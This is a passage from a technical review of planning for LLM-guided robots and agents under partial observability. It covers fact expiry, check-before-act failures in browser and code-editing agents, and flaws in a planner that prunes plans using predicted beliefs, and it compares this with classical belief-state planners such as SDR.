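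Each entry therefore needs a time stamp. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, work out how quickly a fact loses its value. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still holds when the agent acts is

e^(−λΔ_fresh) × e^(−λΔ_act),

where Δ_fresh is the time from the last check to the decision, and Δ_act is the time from the decision to the action. Suppose somebody opens or closes the microwave once an hour on average. The robot looks at the door two minutes before committing to plan A and reaches it ten minutes after. The chance that nobody has touched the door is about 82 percent. Looking at the very moment of commitment would raise this only to 85 percent, because the remaining risk comes from the ten minutes afterwards. (The door might also have changed twice and be open again, so the formula is slightly pessimistic here.)

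A planner could use the formula to set expiry times. If the acceptable risk that the door has changed is 5 percent, a reading expires after about three minutes. The predicate should then return to unknown, not to false. The kitchen's layout, however, can stay in the store for months.

An observation shows that the door was open at 6:00. The claim that it is still open at 6:10 is a prediction, though usually a safe one. It depends on a rate λ, which has to come from some model of the household. Strictly, only the time-stamped observation is grounded, and the planner needs a policy for how long to treat it as current.

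A new fact can also cast doubt on an old one without directly contradicting it. For example, if the family has left for a month's holiday, "there is fresh milk in the fridge" may no longer be true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on conflicts of this kind, and the best model reached only 55.2 percent overall accuracy. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. It therefore seems unwise to rely entirely on a language model to identify which facts to delete.

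Merimi and colleagues give the model a narrower task. When it makes a decision, it lists events that would spoil the plan, and a separate program watches the news for them. In one case, an assistant chooses a restaurant at lunchtime, and a later notice announces emergency works at an electrical substation. The notice doesn't mention the restaurant, but the substation supplies its district. In a set of invented cases that included such indirect links, this method delivered 92.2 percent of the decisive notices, along with 20 misleading ones. Matching the news against all the background information delivered every decisive notice, but also 89 misleading ones.

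Across the experiments, models changed their decision in 91 to 100 percent of cases once the decisive notice arrived, but some were worse at judging whether a change mattered. Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned every plan for which the relevant disruption would be over before the plan began. So a store of facts needs to record when a change starts and ends, and the program that reads it has to compare those times with the time of the action.

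### Checking again at the moment of action

The most direct protection against a fact changing before it is used is to check it again just before acting. Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use", and *Mind the Gap* (2025) described it in language-model agents that read a resource with one tool call and rely on it in the next. In *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents and found all of them vulnerable to at least one kind of change between reading a page and acting on it. On the Forbes homepage, for instance, an ad can load over the spot where the agent is about to click.

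Jiang and colleagues' remedy is a program that logs changes to the page while the agent is thinking and checks the log immediately before the agent acts. If the page has changed, the program cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap between checking the page and acting on it from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. Some gap remains because browsers don't let an outside program do both in a single step. The program ignores some cosmetic changes, but a page with constantly rotating advertisements could still trigger many needless alerts.

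Failures also depended on how an agent specified its target. Agents that clicked on screen coordinates failed when the layout moved, while agents that referred to the button itself often avoided this. If the button had disappeared, the action usually failed visibly. But referring to the button doesn't help when the button stays in place and the price beside it rises from $500 to $700.

A code-editing experiment in *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) shows the same difference more sharply. Althoubi took 640 edits over 224 Python files and specified the correct result of each edit in advance. Althoubi then changed the files slightly, as might happen between when an agent reads a file and when its edit arrives. Some changes shifted the lines and others altered the indentation. Althoubi counted an edit as a silent failure if it went to the wrong place without an error message.

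| How the edit identifies its target | Correct after the file changed | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximately matching text | 97.7% | 2.3% |

A shift of just one line caused edits by line number to silently corrupt 99.1 percent of the files. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 is correct only if the intended code is still on those lines. The agent had good evidence of this when it read the file, but that stopped being true when somebody inserted a line above. The instruction contains nothing the editing program could use to detect the change.

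An edit that quotes the old code includes the fact it depends on. To apply the edit, the program has to find the quoted text in the current file, which re-checks that fact at the moment of writing. If the text has changed, the search fails and the agent can read the file again. Searches often failed with exact matching, which applied only 17.6 percent of the edits, but it never damaged a file without reporting an error.

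This result also depends on what the program does when it finds two matches. In the main experiment, it picked neither. When Althoubi had it take the first match, exact matching failed silently in 2 percent of trials. The quoted text was in the file, but it did not establish which copy the agent's edit was for. Approximate matching became much riskier for edits that changed two places in a file, failing silently in 39 percent of trials.

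Matching re-checks only the text that the agent quoted. If a colleague has renamed a variable elsewhere in the file, the edit can land in the right place and still break the program. The changes in the experiment were also artificial, so it shows what happens once a file has changed, but not how often files change during real work. Still, quoting a few lines takes little effort, and the same idea works elsewhere. An order that includes "only if the price is at most $600" would protect the buyer from a late price rise, as long as the shop's own system checks the condition when it takes the payment.

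### Expected effects

A planner must decide when to record an action's effects. Just after the robot sends the command to open the fridge, the planner can't safely keep the entry "the fridge is closed" or replace it with "the fridge is open." It can mark the predicate unknown and wait for an observation. That could be slow if every step required a new call to a language model.

*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids most of that delay. The language model writes up to five actions at once, each with a short description of the result it expects. The program carries out the actions one at a time and compares each result with its description. If they match, it goes on to the next action without calling the model again. If they don't, it discards the remaining actions, and the model makes a new plan based on what the agent has now observed. The expectations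 help the agent plan ahead, but they don't replace observations.

In one test, the agent tried to put a glass cup into an oven that turned out to be closed. An agent that ignored intermediate results then switched on the oven and waited for the cup to heat, even though the cup wasn't inside. Zhu and colleagues' system stopped after the failed move and opened the oven.

Averaged over three models, an agent that planned each action separately scored 88.8 out of 100 on ALFWorld. An agent that planned actions in batches scored 83.6 when it didn't compare results with what was expected. With that comparison, it scored 88.6 and used 65 percent of the first agent's tokens, weighted by price. The benefit was similar on a benchmark that uses camera images, but the program classified only 29 percent of the compared results there as expected, so it had to replan often.

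Zhu and colleagues also compared the program's visual judgements with human labels. The program was right in 202 of the 232 cases (87 percent) where the action had failed outright, but in only 44 of the 68 (65 percent) where the action had run and the program had to judge whether it had the intended effect. A wrong match may do limited harm in their system, because a later comparison can expose it. But 65 percent accuracy is far too low for adding matches to *w*, where a false match would immediately become a fact that the verifier relies on.

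With software tools, an action may also succeed even though the agent receives an error. A request to send a welcome message can time out after the server has sent the message, and an agent that records a failure and retries will send a second one. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana added a check of the actual state before any retry, which returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" covers cases such as a database that is slow to show a change. In simulations with frequent faults, the share of runs with duplicate actions on this task fell from 72 to 20 percent. Each setting had only 25 runs, and the remaining duplicates show that the check can itself read an outdated state.

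*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) likewise found that checking the real state reduced false claims about the outcome. The check made no difference for a GPT model that already reported more cautiously.

The planner can often combine this check with the next one because, as Suh and colleagues point out, the precondition of one action is usually the intended effect of the action before it. Before the robot reaches into the fridge for the apple, it has to confirm that the fridge is open, which also shows whether the previous command worked. No action follows the last one, so after putting the apple in the microwave, the robot has to look again before the planner can record the goal as reached.

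## How predictions narrow the candidate plans

AEC uses its world model to decide which queries the robot can skip. If the model predicts with high confidence that one of a plan's preconditions is false, the planner drops the plan, so the robot doesn't have to check anything else that only this plan needs.

### The loop

Qu gives the procedure in short pseudocode. A language model first writes a small set *H* of candidate plans and lists each plan's preconditions, with the value each must have. The planner collects the unresolved preconditions of all these plans and then repeats five steps.

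1. It picks an unresolved precondition *p*.
2. The world model receives *p* and the grounded store *w*, and returns a score μ for whether *p* is true and an uncertainty σ about that score.
3. If μ is within a margin ε of 0.5, or if σ exceeds a threshold τ, the robot queries *p* and the answer goes into *w*.
4. Otherwise the planner rounds μ to true or false and stores the result in *ŵ* as a belief.
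5. Either way, the planner drops the plans that expect the opposite value.

The loop ends when nothing is left to resolve, no plans remain, or the robot has used all its allowed queries. The planner then passes the best-scoring remaining plan to the verifier, which reads only *w*. The pseudocode doesn't specify how to pick the next precondition or score the plans.

Step 5 needs a convention that is missing from the paper. A plan has expected values only for its own preconditions, so plan B has none for "the apple is in the fridge". The published test keeps a plan only if its expected value equals the new one. A program that applied this strictly would drop B for having nothing to compare, and a low score for the fridge would delete all three plans at once. The sensible reading keeps any plan that doesn't mention the predicate:

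*H* ← {*h* ∈ *H* : *p* ∉ Pre(*h*) or expected(*h*, *p*) = *v*},

where *v* is the value that the planner has just observed or predicted. Under this reading, a belief that the apple *is* in the fridge removes nothing, because B and C never mention the fridge. In the introduction to the apple task, that same belief ruled out both of them. For this to work, each plan has to list the other locations as false, or the planner needs a rule that an apple can only be in one place at a time.

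### One run of the apple task

Suppose the household usually keeps its fruit in the open, so the model's scores differ from the earlier ones. The margin ε is 0.1, and σ stays below τ.

| Predicate | μ | What the planner does | Plans left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apple is in the fridge | 0.08 | Stores the belief "false" | B, C |
| The apple is on the counter | 0.55 | Sends the robot to look, which finds the apple | B, C |
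| The apple is in the cabinet | 0.10 | Stores the belief "false" | B |
| The microwave is open | 0.90 | Stores the belief "true" | B |

The robot has taken one step, to the counter, and has not opened the fridge or the cabinet, which would have taken two steps each. It also didn't need a prediction about the cabinet, because the one-place rule would have removed plan C once the robot had seen the apple on the counter. The loop requests a prediction anyway because it counts a precondition as unresolved unless the precondition itself appears in one of the two stores, even if the grounded facts already imply the answer.

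### A belief where the verifier needs a fact

Plan B is the only plan left, and it is the right one if the microwave is open. The verifier rejects it because the grounded store contains the apple on the counter but nothing about the microwave, whose score of 0.90 went into *ŵ*. The published pseudocode then returns failure, even though the robot has 49 of its 50 steps left and is one step away from the microwave.

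The cause is the definition of "unresolved". A precondition leaves the unresolved list as soon as it is in either store, so the loop never queries a precondition that is stored as a belief. This is fine for plans that the planner drops. But the verifier needs facts for the preconditions of the plan that the planner keeps, and each confident prediction leaves it with a belief instead.

Better predictions make this worse. In the earlier kitchen example, the model gave the fridge 80 percent, the counter 15, the cabinet 5 and an open microwave 90. With ε at 0.1 and low σ, the loop would store all four as beliefs. If the planner applied the one-place rule or acted on the low scores, only plan A would remain before the robot had looked at anything. The verifier would find no evidence for either of A's preconditions and reject it, even if the model had been right about all four. A perfect and fully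 confident model would fail the same way on every task with a precondition that the robot hadn't already observed and couldn't infer.

Qu reports that AEC completes nearly all the ALFWorld tasks, so the program used in the experiments presumably does something that the pseudocode omits. It may replan after a rejection by the verifier, which the paper's description of its metrics lists as one trigger for replanning. However, the pseudocode has no such step, and the replanning triggers in the appendix apply only after the planner has committed to a plan.

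Another round might not help. The belief store would start empty, but a deterministic model would receive the same grounded facts and return the same 0.90, so the planner would store the same belief and the verifier would reject plan B again. A language model's answers vary somewhat between calls, so a later round might produce a score that triggers a query, but relying on that variation is a poor way to get the robot to check the microwave.

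The repair is simple. Before calling the verifier, the planner lists what the leading plan *h* still needs,

*R* = {*p* ∈ Pre(*h*) : *p* is not in *w* and does not follow from *w*},

and queries each item, whatever *ŵ* contains. If an answer contradicts the plan, the planner drops it and does the same for the next one. In the apple task, *R* contains only "the microwave is open". If the door is open, plan B passes. If it is closed, the planner has run out of plans, but it now knows why and can write one that includes opening the door. It should also hold back enough of its query allowance for this stage, or the loop could spend everything on comparing plans and leave nothing for certifying the winner.

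With the repair, the robot needs two checking steps instead of the six needed to check all four places. The saving comes entirely from the fridge and the cabinet. The prediction about the microwave saved nothing, because the robot had to look there anyway. Under a grounded-only check, predictions can save queries only about plans the robot won't carry out.

### When the apple is in the fridge

Now suppose the model returns the same scores but the apple is in the fridge. The planner removes plan A, the only plan that could have worked, because of the 0.08 score. The robot walks to the counter and finds no apple, so the planner removes plan B. It also removes plan C because the cabinet scores 0.10. No plans are left, so the loop stops and the planner reports failure after one step. The final round of queries can't help because there is no leading plan to query.

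The planner has now ruled out every place on its list, even though the apple has to be somewhere. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, because a place with an 8 or 10 percent chance of holding the apple probably doesn't hold it. Suppose a kitchen has ten drawers and the model gives each a 10 percent chance of holding the corkscrew. Each score is far enough from 0.5 to count as "false", so the planner would drop all ten plans without opening a drawer. This is the lottery paradox in philosophy, in which each ticket will almost certainly lose even though one of them has to win. Applying Reiter's closed-world assumption to "P(a) or P(b)" leads to a similar error, because it makes both P(a) and P(b) false.

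AEC's guarantee still holds, because it covers only plans that the planner commits to, and here it committed to none. Qu describes predictions as affecting efficiency and not feasibility. This is true of committed plans, but a robot that gives up while a feasible plan exists fails at a task it could have completed. Qu mentions such failures in the limitations section but attributes them to errors in reading the scene or answering queries. Wrong beliefs can also cause them, even when every observation is correct.

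Wrongly pruning a plan can also leave the robot with a worse one. Suppose a fourth plan is to fetch another apple from a bowl upstairs. If the model wrongly rules out the fridge, this plan can pass every check and reach the goal after a long walk. No action fails and no observation contradicts a precondition, so nothing prompts the planner to reconsider the fridge.

The more predictions a plan is checked against, the greater the risk that it will be wrongly eliminated, because a single wrong prediction can eliminate it. Risk also grows with the number of guesses a plan relies on.

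### Keeping predictions out of predictions

The planner fails in the fridge example partly because it never revises its first prediction. The model gave the fridge a probability of 0.08 before anyone had looked at the counter. Finding the counter empty makes the fridge more likely. If the apple must be in one of the three places, and 0.08 and 0.10 were good estimates of the relative chances for the fridge and the cabinet, the fridge now has a probability of 0.08 / 0.18, or 44 percent. That is within ε of 0.5, so the planner would have sent the robot to look if it had made a new prediction. It doesn't make one because "the apple is in the fridge" already has an entry in *ŵ*.

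This is easy to fix because the model is given only grounded facts, so every belief in *ŵ* depends only on *w*. As long as *w* stays the same, the planner can request predictions in any order and, if the model is deterministic, end up with the same plans. If beliefs could feed other beliefs, the order would matter. The beliefs expire whenever *w* changes, so after each query the planner can empty *ŵ*, request new predictions, and restore any plan it dropped because of a prediction the model no longer makes. This takes extra calls to the model but no extra steps, and the planner must keep a record of the plans it dropped and why.

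A new round of planning has some of the same effect because it starts with an empty belief store and the updated facts. It could help the robot find the apple in the fridge, but not the corkscrew, because the robot looked at nothing in the first round and so has no new facts that would change the model's scores.

Some systems do feed predictions back into the model. A prompt in *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026) gives a language model its current belief about where an object is, the place the robot just inspected, how much of that place was visible, whether the object was there, and what else was there. The model then picks the most likely location. The prompt stays short because the old belief replaces the full history, and the visibility figure lets the model treat a partial view of a shelf as weak evidence.

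Bayes' rule also updates an old belief with a new observation. It counts each observation once, but a language model might count its earlier guess as new evidence, as in the shopping example.

Predictions about the future are harder to keep separate from facts. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin et al., 2026) describes an agent that imagines several possible actions, predicts what it would observe after each, and repeats the process from there. With four actions at each point and a depth of three, it may make up to 84 predictions before it acts, most of them based on other predictions. An agent that relies on a language model to work out the effects of its actions has little choice but to plan this way. AEC can use the stricter rule because its actions come with written preconditions and effects. The model only has to guess what is true now, and the planner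 works out the consequences.

Holt and colleagues improve the predictions with short facts that the language model extracts after each episode, such as the position of a hole in the ice. The agent keeps a fact if adding it makes the model's predictions about that same episode more accurate, and discards it if observations in the next episode contradict it. The facts come from experience, but Holt and colleagues call the filter a heuristic check inside the model, and a false statement could pass if it happened to improve the predictions. AEC, by contrast, would need to observe the hole before recording it in *w*.

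### Deleting a plan or moving it down the list

A planner can use the same scores to rank its plans instead of deleting them. In the fridge example, it would put B first, then C and A. The robot would find the counter empty, open the cabinet and then the fridge, and have the apple after five steps of searching, so the bad prediction would only have lengthened the search.

Deleting unlikely plans has little benefit over ranking them last. AEC starts from a small set of plans, so storing the unlikely ones takes almost no memory. Deletion mainly saves the robot from querying their preconditions. Ranking saves just as much by postponing those queries, since the robot never has to make them if a likelier plan passes the check.

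Deletion does make it clear when the planner needs to write more plans, because the list is empty. A ranking can instead keep sending the robot to less and less likely places. A planner that ranks its plans therefore needs a rule for when to stop, such as stopping when it estimates that a place not on the list is more likely than any place on it.

Some facts justify deleting a plan. If the robot has looked over the whole counter and found no apple, plan B can't work as written. The planner can use observations to remove plans and predictions to order the rest, which is stricter than AEC's rule but loses very little.

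*O-STaR* (2026) describes a robot search system that works roughly this way. It keeps a count for every place where an object might be. The language model's guesses set the initial counts, and sightings add to them. If place *i* has count α*ᵢ*, its probability is

P(*i*) = α*ᵢ* / Σ*ⱼ* α*ⱼ*.

Suppose the counts for the apple's location start at 7 for the counter, 2 for the cabinet and 1 for the fridge. After ten sightings in the fridge, the fridge's probability rises from 10 percent to 11/20, or 55 percent. Observations of a household with unusual habits can therefore override the model's general knowledge, which would be impossible if the fridge plan had been deleted. In tests over several simulated days, the initial guesses made early searches more successful, and updating the counts worked better than a fixed ranking by a language model.

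Even a weak guess can be useful in a ranking. Miura (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, had two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, generate furnished rooms, and used those rooms to estimate where in a room an object is likely to stand. Miura then calculated how much of a real room a robot would search before finding the object. Compared with treating every spot as equally likely, the models' estimates reduced the search by between 1.5 and 7.7 percent of the room's area. That was only 10 to 32 percent of the reduction achieved with estimates based on real room layouts. Smoothing both sets of estimates narrowed the gap, but those based on real layouts still did better in every type of room. A robot that used the models' guesses to order its search would gain a little, but it might never find the object if it ruled out every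 spot they rated as unlikely.

### Setting the thresholds

A planner that deletes plans must decide how sure to be before deleting one. Qu used two numbers, ε and τ, to account for different kinds of uncertainty. Qu kept ε the same in all the experiments and chose τ on a validation set of tasks kept separate from the final test.

The margin ε sets how close to 0.5 a score must be to trigger a query. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that about a tenth of the predicates scored 0.1 are true, about a fifth of those scored 0.2, and so on. A belief stored at score μ is then wrong with probability μ or 1 − μ, whichever is smaller. With ε at 0.1, the planner accepts any score up to 0.4 as "false", and beliefs scored 0.4 are wrong 40 percent of the time. Keeping every belief's chance of error to at most 5 percent would require an ε of 0.45. In the apple task, all four scores would then trigger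 queries, and the robot would take the same six steps as without a model.

The threshold τ applies to σ, the uncertainty about the score itself. A model might give 0.5 for "this coin landed heads" because coins are fair, or for "this household owns a juicer" because it has no relevant evidence. σ should be low for the coin and high for the juicer. But a low σ doesn't make the individual case more certain. A model with excellent evidence that a tenth of households keep apples in the cabinet can return 0.10 with a very low σ, and the apple will still be in the cabinet in one home out of ten.

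σ is also hard to estimate. Qu's world model is based on a language model and produces an ensemble of answers, so disagreement among them can serve as a sign of uncertainty. Answers that come from the same training data tend to share the same mistakes, though. If all of them expect fruit in a bowl, they will agree confidently about a household that keeps it in the fridge. Qu adjusts the raw confidence signals using held-out tasks, which should help in similar rooms and may do little for an unusual one. That adjustment also applies to σ. Even a perfect σ wouldn't correct a score μ that is systematically too low.

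Fixed thresholds don't account for how much depends on a prediction. All three plans need the microwave to be open. If the model scored that at 0.38, AEC would store it as false and drop every plan, saving only one step. A simple safeguard would be to query any predicate whose predicted value would rule out all the remaining plans. More generally, the planner should require more certainty when a prediction would remove many plans or when a query takes few steps. Qu suggests future work on learning thresholds that adapt to each case.

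### How well language models predict what they cannot see

How much pruning is safe depends on how accurate the predictions are. *Break Out the Silverware* (Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman, 2025) reports the closest measurement to the apple task. Its 100 examples come from 74 participants' kitchens, and each includes a photograph, the name of an item and the drawer or cabinet where the household kept it. The items included bottle openers, plastic containers, painkillers and screwdrivers, and the average photograph showed about 19 possible containers.

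The best system described each container in words and had a language model choose one. It was right 23 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for random guessing. General-purpose models that worked directly from the photograph were right 1 to 8 percent of the time, but they had to draw a box around the right container, so some of their errors may have come from misplacing the box. Newer models might be better at both choosing the container and drawing the box. But three people who didn't know the kitchens scored only 27, 36 and 38 percent, which suggests that a photograph often doesn't contain enough information to identify the right container.

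These results also show that accuracy can be misleading. AEC queries one predicate at a time, such as "the bottle opener is in drawer 4". With 19 containers, a model that always answered no would be right about 95 percent of the time, but it would remove every plan for finding the bottle opener. A test of a world model for pruning should therefore measure how often the feasible plan survives.

Most published measurements concern a different task, predicting what the environment will return after an action. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five text environments and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. On ALFWorld, seven models without special training scored 35 to 65 percent, and 57 to 77 percent after seeing three examples. Two much smaller models that the researchers trained on tens of thousands of recorded attempts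 scored more than 99 percent.

The ALFWorld models received a full description of the initial state, so they didn't need to guess what was in a closed drawer. Their near-perfect score is therefore little evidence of how well they guess hidden facts. In TextWorld, another set of text games, Li and colleagues couldn't supply the full state, and the same trained models reached about 70 percent. Some of those errors may only be differences in wording, but the contrast suggests that models can learn an environment's rules very well and still be uncertain about what they haven't seen.

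A survey of the field, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), describes the large gap between prompted and specially trained models as one of its most consistent findings. A planner that relies on an off-the-shelf language model is therefore likely to have accuracy closer to the lower figures, though the exact numbers depend heavily on the test. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that training raised accuracy on ALFWorld from 16.8 to 76.2 percent. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the same method and measured a rise from 46 to 57 percent, using another language model to judge the predictions.

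Che and colleagues also found that agents can act successfully even when they predict poorly. They trained some agents to predict observations that belonged to other situations. When these agents could choose from a list of allowed actions, they predicted correctly only 27 percent of the time but completed 34.6 percent of ALFWorld tasks on a single attempt. Agents trained on the correct data completed 37.3 percent, and untrained agents completed 11.5 percent. A rise in an agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that its world model has improved. Accurate predictions could matter more in AEC, because these agents chose their actions directly and didn't use predictions to delete plans.

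A planner also needs to recognize when the evidence doesn't settle a question. *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this that uses pictures of cluttered tables. A picture might show two apples and a speaker that hides part of the table. "There are at least two apples" is then true, while "there are exactly two apples" is undetermined, because a third could be behind the speaker. A claim is true if it holds in every complete scene that fits the pictures, false if it holds in none, and otherwise undetermined.

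Seventeen models not trained for the test, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave the correct answer of these three in 30 to 46 percent of cases. A small model trained for the test reached 62 percent, but only 48 percent in rooms with new layouts. The test is artificial, and some models may have had trouble recognizing the objects. Even so, the low scores suggest a risk for AEC, where a model that treats an open question as settled can delete a plan that works.

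The same definition suggests a safe standard for pruning. A planner could drop a plan only if the plan fails in every scene that fits the observations. If those observations were correct, the planner would never drop a feasible plan. But it would keep most of its plans for much longer, because observations rule out very little about what is behind a closed door.

### Choosing what to ask

Even with good scores, the planner has to decide which precondition to query first. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) is an early test of whether language models can do this. Each problem was missing at most one crucial fact, and the model had to pick the question that would supply it. In the planning problems, the model received only a partial description of how some blocks were stacked and had to ask for what it needed to determine the shortest plan.

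The best models of the time, o1-preview and an experimental Gemini 2.0, chose correctly in 42 and 47 percent of the planning problems, although both scored above 80 percent on school mathematics. Solving a problem and finding the missing fact seem to be partly separate skills. On only the planning problems that the Gemini model could solve with all the facts supplied, its score rose to just 54 percent. In another test, the models could answer "not sure" when a fact was missing. That was the right answer in 41.8 percent of the planning cases, but three leading models gave it in only 0.7 to 4.6 percent. Those models are long out of date, but the table-top test by Wang and colleagues suggests that newer models have the same weakness, at least with pictures. When asked which further view would settle a claim, the 17 untrained models were right in 8 to 35 percent of cases.

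Training an agent only on whether it finishes the task may not teach it to ask good questions. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to diagnose simulated patients by questioning them, and its accuracy rose from 41 to 61 percent. When they replaced every patient's answer with "unknown", accuracy fell by almost 11 points for the untrained model but only 5.5 for the trained one, so the trained model relied less on the patients' answers.

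Zou and colleagues suggest the problem arises because a good question earns no reward if the agent doesn't use the answer, while an agent that asks poor questions gets little practice using answers. Their remedy gives credit to individual steps, such as a question that brings out something new, and it improved final results by up to 60 points on some tasks.

AEC has an explicit list of plans and their preconditions, so an ordinary program, rather than a language model, can choose queries by working out what each answer would change. A query is worth making only if some possible answer would change which plan the planner prefers or whether that plan can pass the check. A query about an ambiguous precondition of an already unlikely plan may not meet this criterion, yet AEC's thresholds would still send the robot to look.

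In the kitchen where the fridge had an 80 percent chance of holding the apple, the counter 15 and the cabinet 5, the robot could search in that order and take an average of 2 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.3 steps. If it started with the counter because that takes only one step, the average would be 1 + 0.85 × 2 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.8. The fridge is the best place to look first because the model assigns it a high probability, but that same probability would lead AEC's loop to store a belief about the apple's location without looking.

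## Earlier planners that guess while searching and check before acting

Planners guessed at hidden facts long before AEC, and researchers have proved how much harm a wrong guess can do in some of them. These planners use guesses to choose which plan to try first, but permanently rule out a plan only on the basis of a check.

### Planning for a few kitchens at a time

*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) describes a planner called SDR (Sample, Determinize, Replan). SDR keeps track of every state that fits the initial description and the observations so far. Planning researchers call this set the "belief state", but unlike the beliefs in *ŵ*, it contains no predictions. In the apple task, it starts as all six possible kitchens.

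Planning for every possible state quickly becomes too slow, so SDR samples a few and plans as if there were no others. It also picks one of the sampled states and assumes that every observation will be what it would be in that state. Ordinary planning software can solve this simpler problem, but it may use an action only if the action's preconditions would hold at that point in the plan in every sampled state that the assumed observations haven't ruled out.

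Suppose SDR samples two kitchens. The microwave is open in both, but the apple is on the counter in one and in the fridge in the other. SDR assumes the apple is on the counter. In the problems SDR usually solves, looking is a separate action, so the plan has to include it. In this plan, the robot goes to the counter, looks for the apple, takes it, goes to the microwave and puts it in. The robot has to look at the counter because the two kitchens differ there, but the plan doesn't include a look at the microwave because it is open in both.

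The robot finds the apple on the counter. Two of the original six kitchens are still possible, one with the microwave open and one with it closed. Taking the apple is safe in both. But before the robot puts the apple in the microwave, SDR finds that the action would fail in the kitchen with the closed door. It doesn't execute the action, adds that kitchen to its sample and plans again. The new plan has to work in both kitchens, so it starts by looking at the door.

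If *b* is the set of possible states, SDR's rule is that the robot may execute action *a* only if

Pre(*a*) ⊆ *s* for every *s* ∈ *b*.

SDR can test this without listing all the states. It assumes that the precondition is false now and works backwards through the robot's actions. Nothing the robot has done could have moved the microwave door, so the door is closed now only if it was closed at the start. A logic solver then searches for an initial state in which the door is closed and that agrees with all the observations. If it finds one, the action is unsafe; otherwise, the precondition is certain.

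When SDR's check fails, it produces a counterexample that the next plan has to account for, which is why the robot looks at the microwave. AEC's published loop lacks this step, so a confident prediction about the door leads only to a rejection. But SDR checks one action at a time, so the robot was already holding the apple when SDR found the problem with the microwave. AEC checks the whole plan before the robot starts, which matters when early actions are hard to undo.

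Brafman and Shani prove that an idealized SDR, which plans with the full set of possible states, reaches the goal after finitely many steps. If a plan fails, the state that SDR assumed can't be the real one, so each failure removes at least one possibility. In the apple task, that allows at most six plans. The proof requires that, whatever has happened so far, the robot can still reach the goal and know that it has. Sampling the states weakens this guarantee, because SDR could keep producing plans that fail the check. Keeping every counterexample in the sample restores the guarantee.

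Brafman and Shani got good results on the standard test problems with only two sampled states. Larger samples clearly helped only in Wumpus, a game in which the agent crosses a grid with hidden monsters and can smell them from neighbouring squares. Brafman and Shani suspect that the test problems were too easy for sample size to matter much.

They also tested a version that looks at anything unknown whenever looking doesn't change the world. This reduced the average number of actions from 519 to 188 on the largest problem with locked doors, but increased it from 80 to 173 on the largest Wumpus grid. So how much to look depends on the task, even when every action is safe.

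SDR's check protects the agent only from dangers that the preconditions in the action descriptions rule out. In the standard Wumpus game, the agent may enter a square only if the square is known to be safe. Brafman and Shani removed this precondition and let the monsters kill the agent instead. All versions of SDR then failed at every grid size tested, while CLG, an earlier planner that considers all possible states, solved every one. SDR planned for a single assumed state in which its route was safe, and the check passed because the rules now allowed the agent to walk into a monster. AEC's verifier has the same limitation. If the description of heating food doesn't require the microwave to be free of metal, a plan can pass even when there is a spoon in the microwave.

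### Which mistakes are safe

The set of possible states has to be correct for SDR's check to mean anything. Bonet and Geffner (2014), in *Belief Tracking for Planning with Sensing*, study how to keep it correct as the robot acts and observes. Let *F*(*a*, *s*) be the states that action *a* might produce from *s*, and *O*(*s*, *a*) the observations the robot might make in state *s* after that action. When the robot performs *a* and observes *o*, the set changes in two steps:

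*b*ₐ = {*s*′ : *s*′ ∈ *F*(*a*, *s*) for some *s* ∈ *b*}

*b*ₐᵒ = {*s* ∈ *b*ₐ : *o* ∈ *O*(*s*, *a*)}.

If the fridge door sometimes sticks, then after the command to open it, *b*ₐ contains states with the door open and states with it still closed. The next observation removes one group, so the planner never has to assume that the command worked. With exact tracking, it can determine "with certainty" whether an action's preconditions hold.

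Some of these certainties come from inference. If the robot finds no apple on the counter or in the fridge, the apple is in the cabinet in every kitchen still possible, so the planner can infer its location before the robot opens the cabinet. This inference is sound only if the initial list of possible kitchens was complete. If the apple is upstairs and the list left out that possibility, the planner will treat a false location as certain.

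Exact tracking can take exponential time, but a planner only needs to know about preconditions, goals and observations. Bonet and Geffner therefore split the problem into smaller ones, each containing only the variables relevant to one of these. For twenty containers whose doors don't affect each other, twenty separate records with two possibilities each are enough. For problems that are harder to split, they use an approximation called beam tracking, which is fast enough to play large games of Minesweeper and Battleship in real time. Beam tracking may keep some states that the evidence has ruled out, but it never drops one that is still possible.

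Bonet, Formica and Ponte (2017), in *Completeness of Online Planners for Partially Observable Deterministic Tasks*, explain why this kind of error is safe. If an action's preconditions hold in every state of a larger set, they also hold in every state of the true set inside it. Extra states can only make the planner more cautious, though too many may leave it with no permitted action. But if the planner mistakenly drops the real state, it may approve an action that can't work.

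The same reasoning applies to AEC's grounded store, because *w* stands for all the states that agree with its entries. A missing entry only leaves that set larger than necessary, but a false entry excludes the kitchen's actual state.

Bonet and colleagues also show that a planner can reach its goal without good guesses. If it tracks the possible states exactly, and the goal stays reachable whatever the robot has done so far, a planner that picks at random among the permitted actions will reach the goal with probability 1. Good guesses affect only the speed, but they are still valuable because random choice might take extremely long.

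### Assuming that the way is clear

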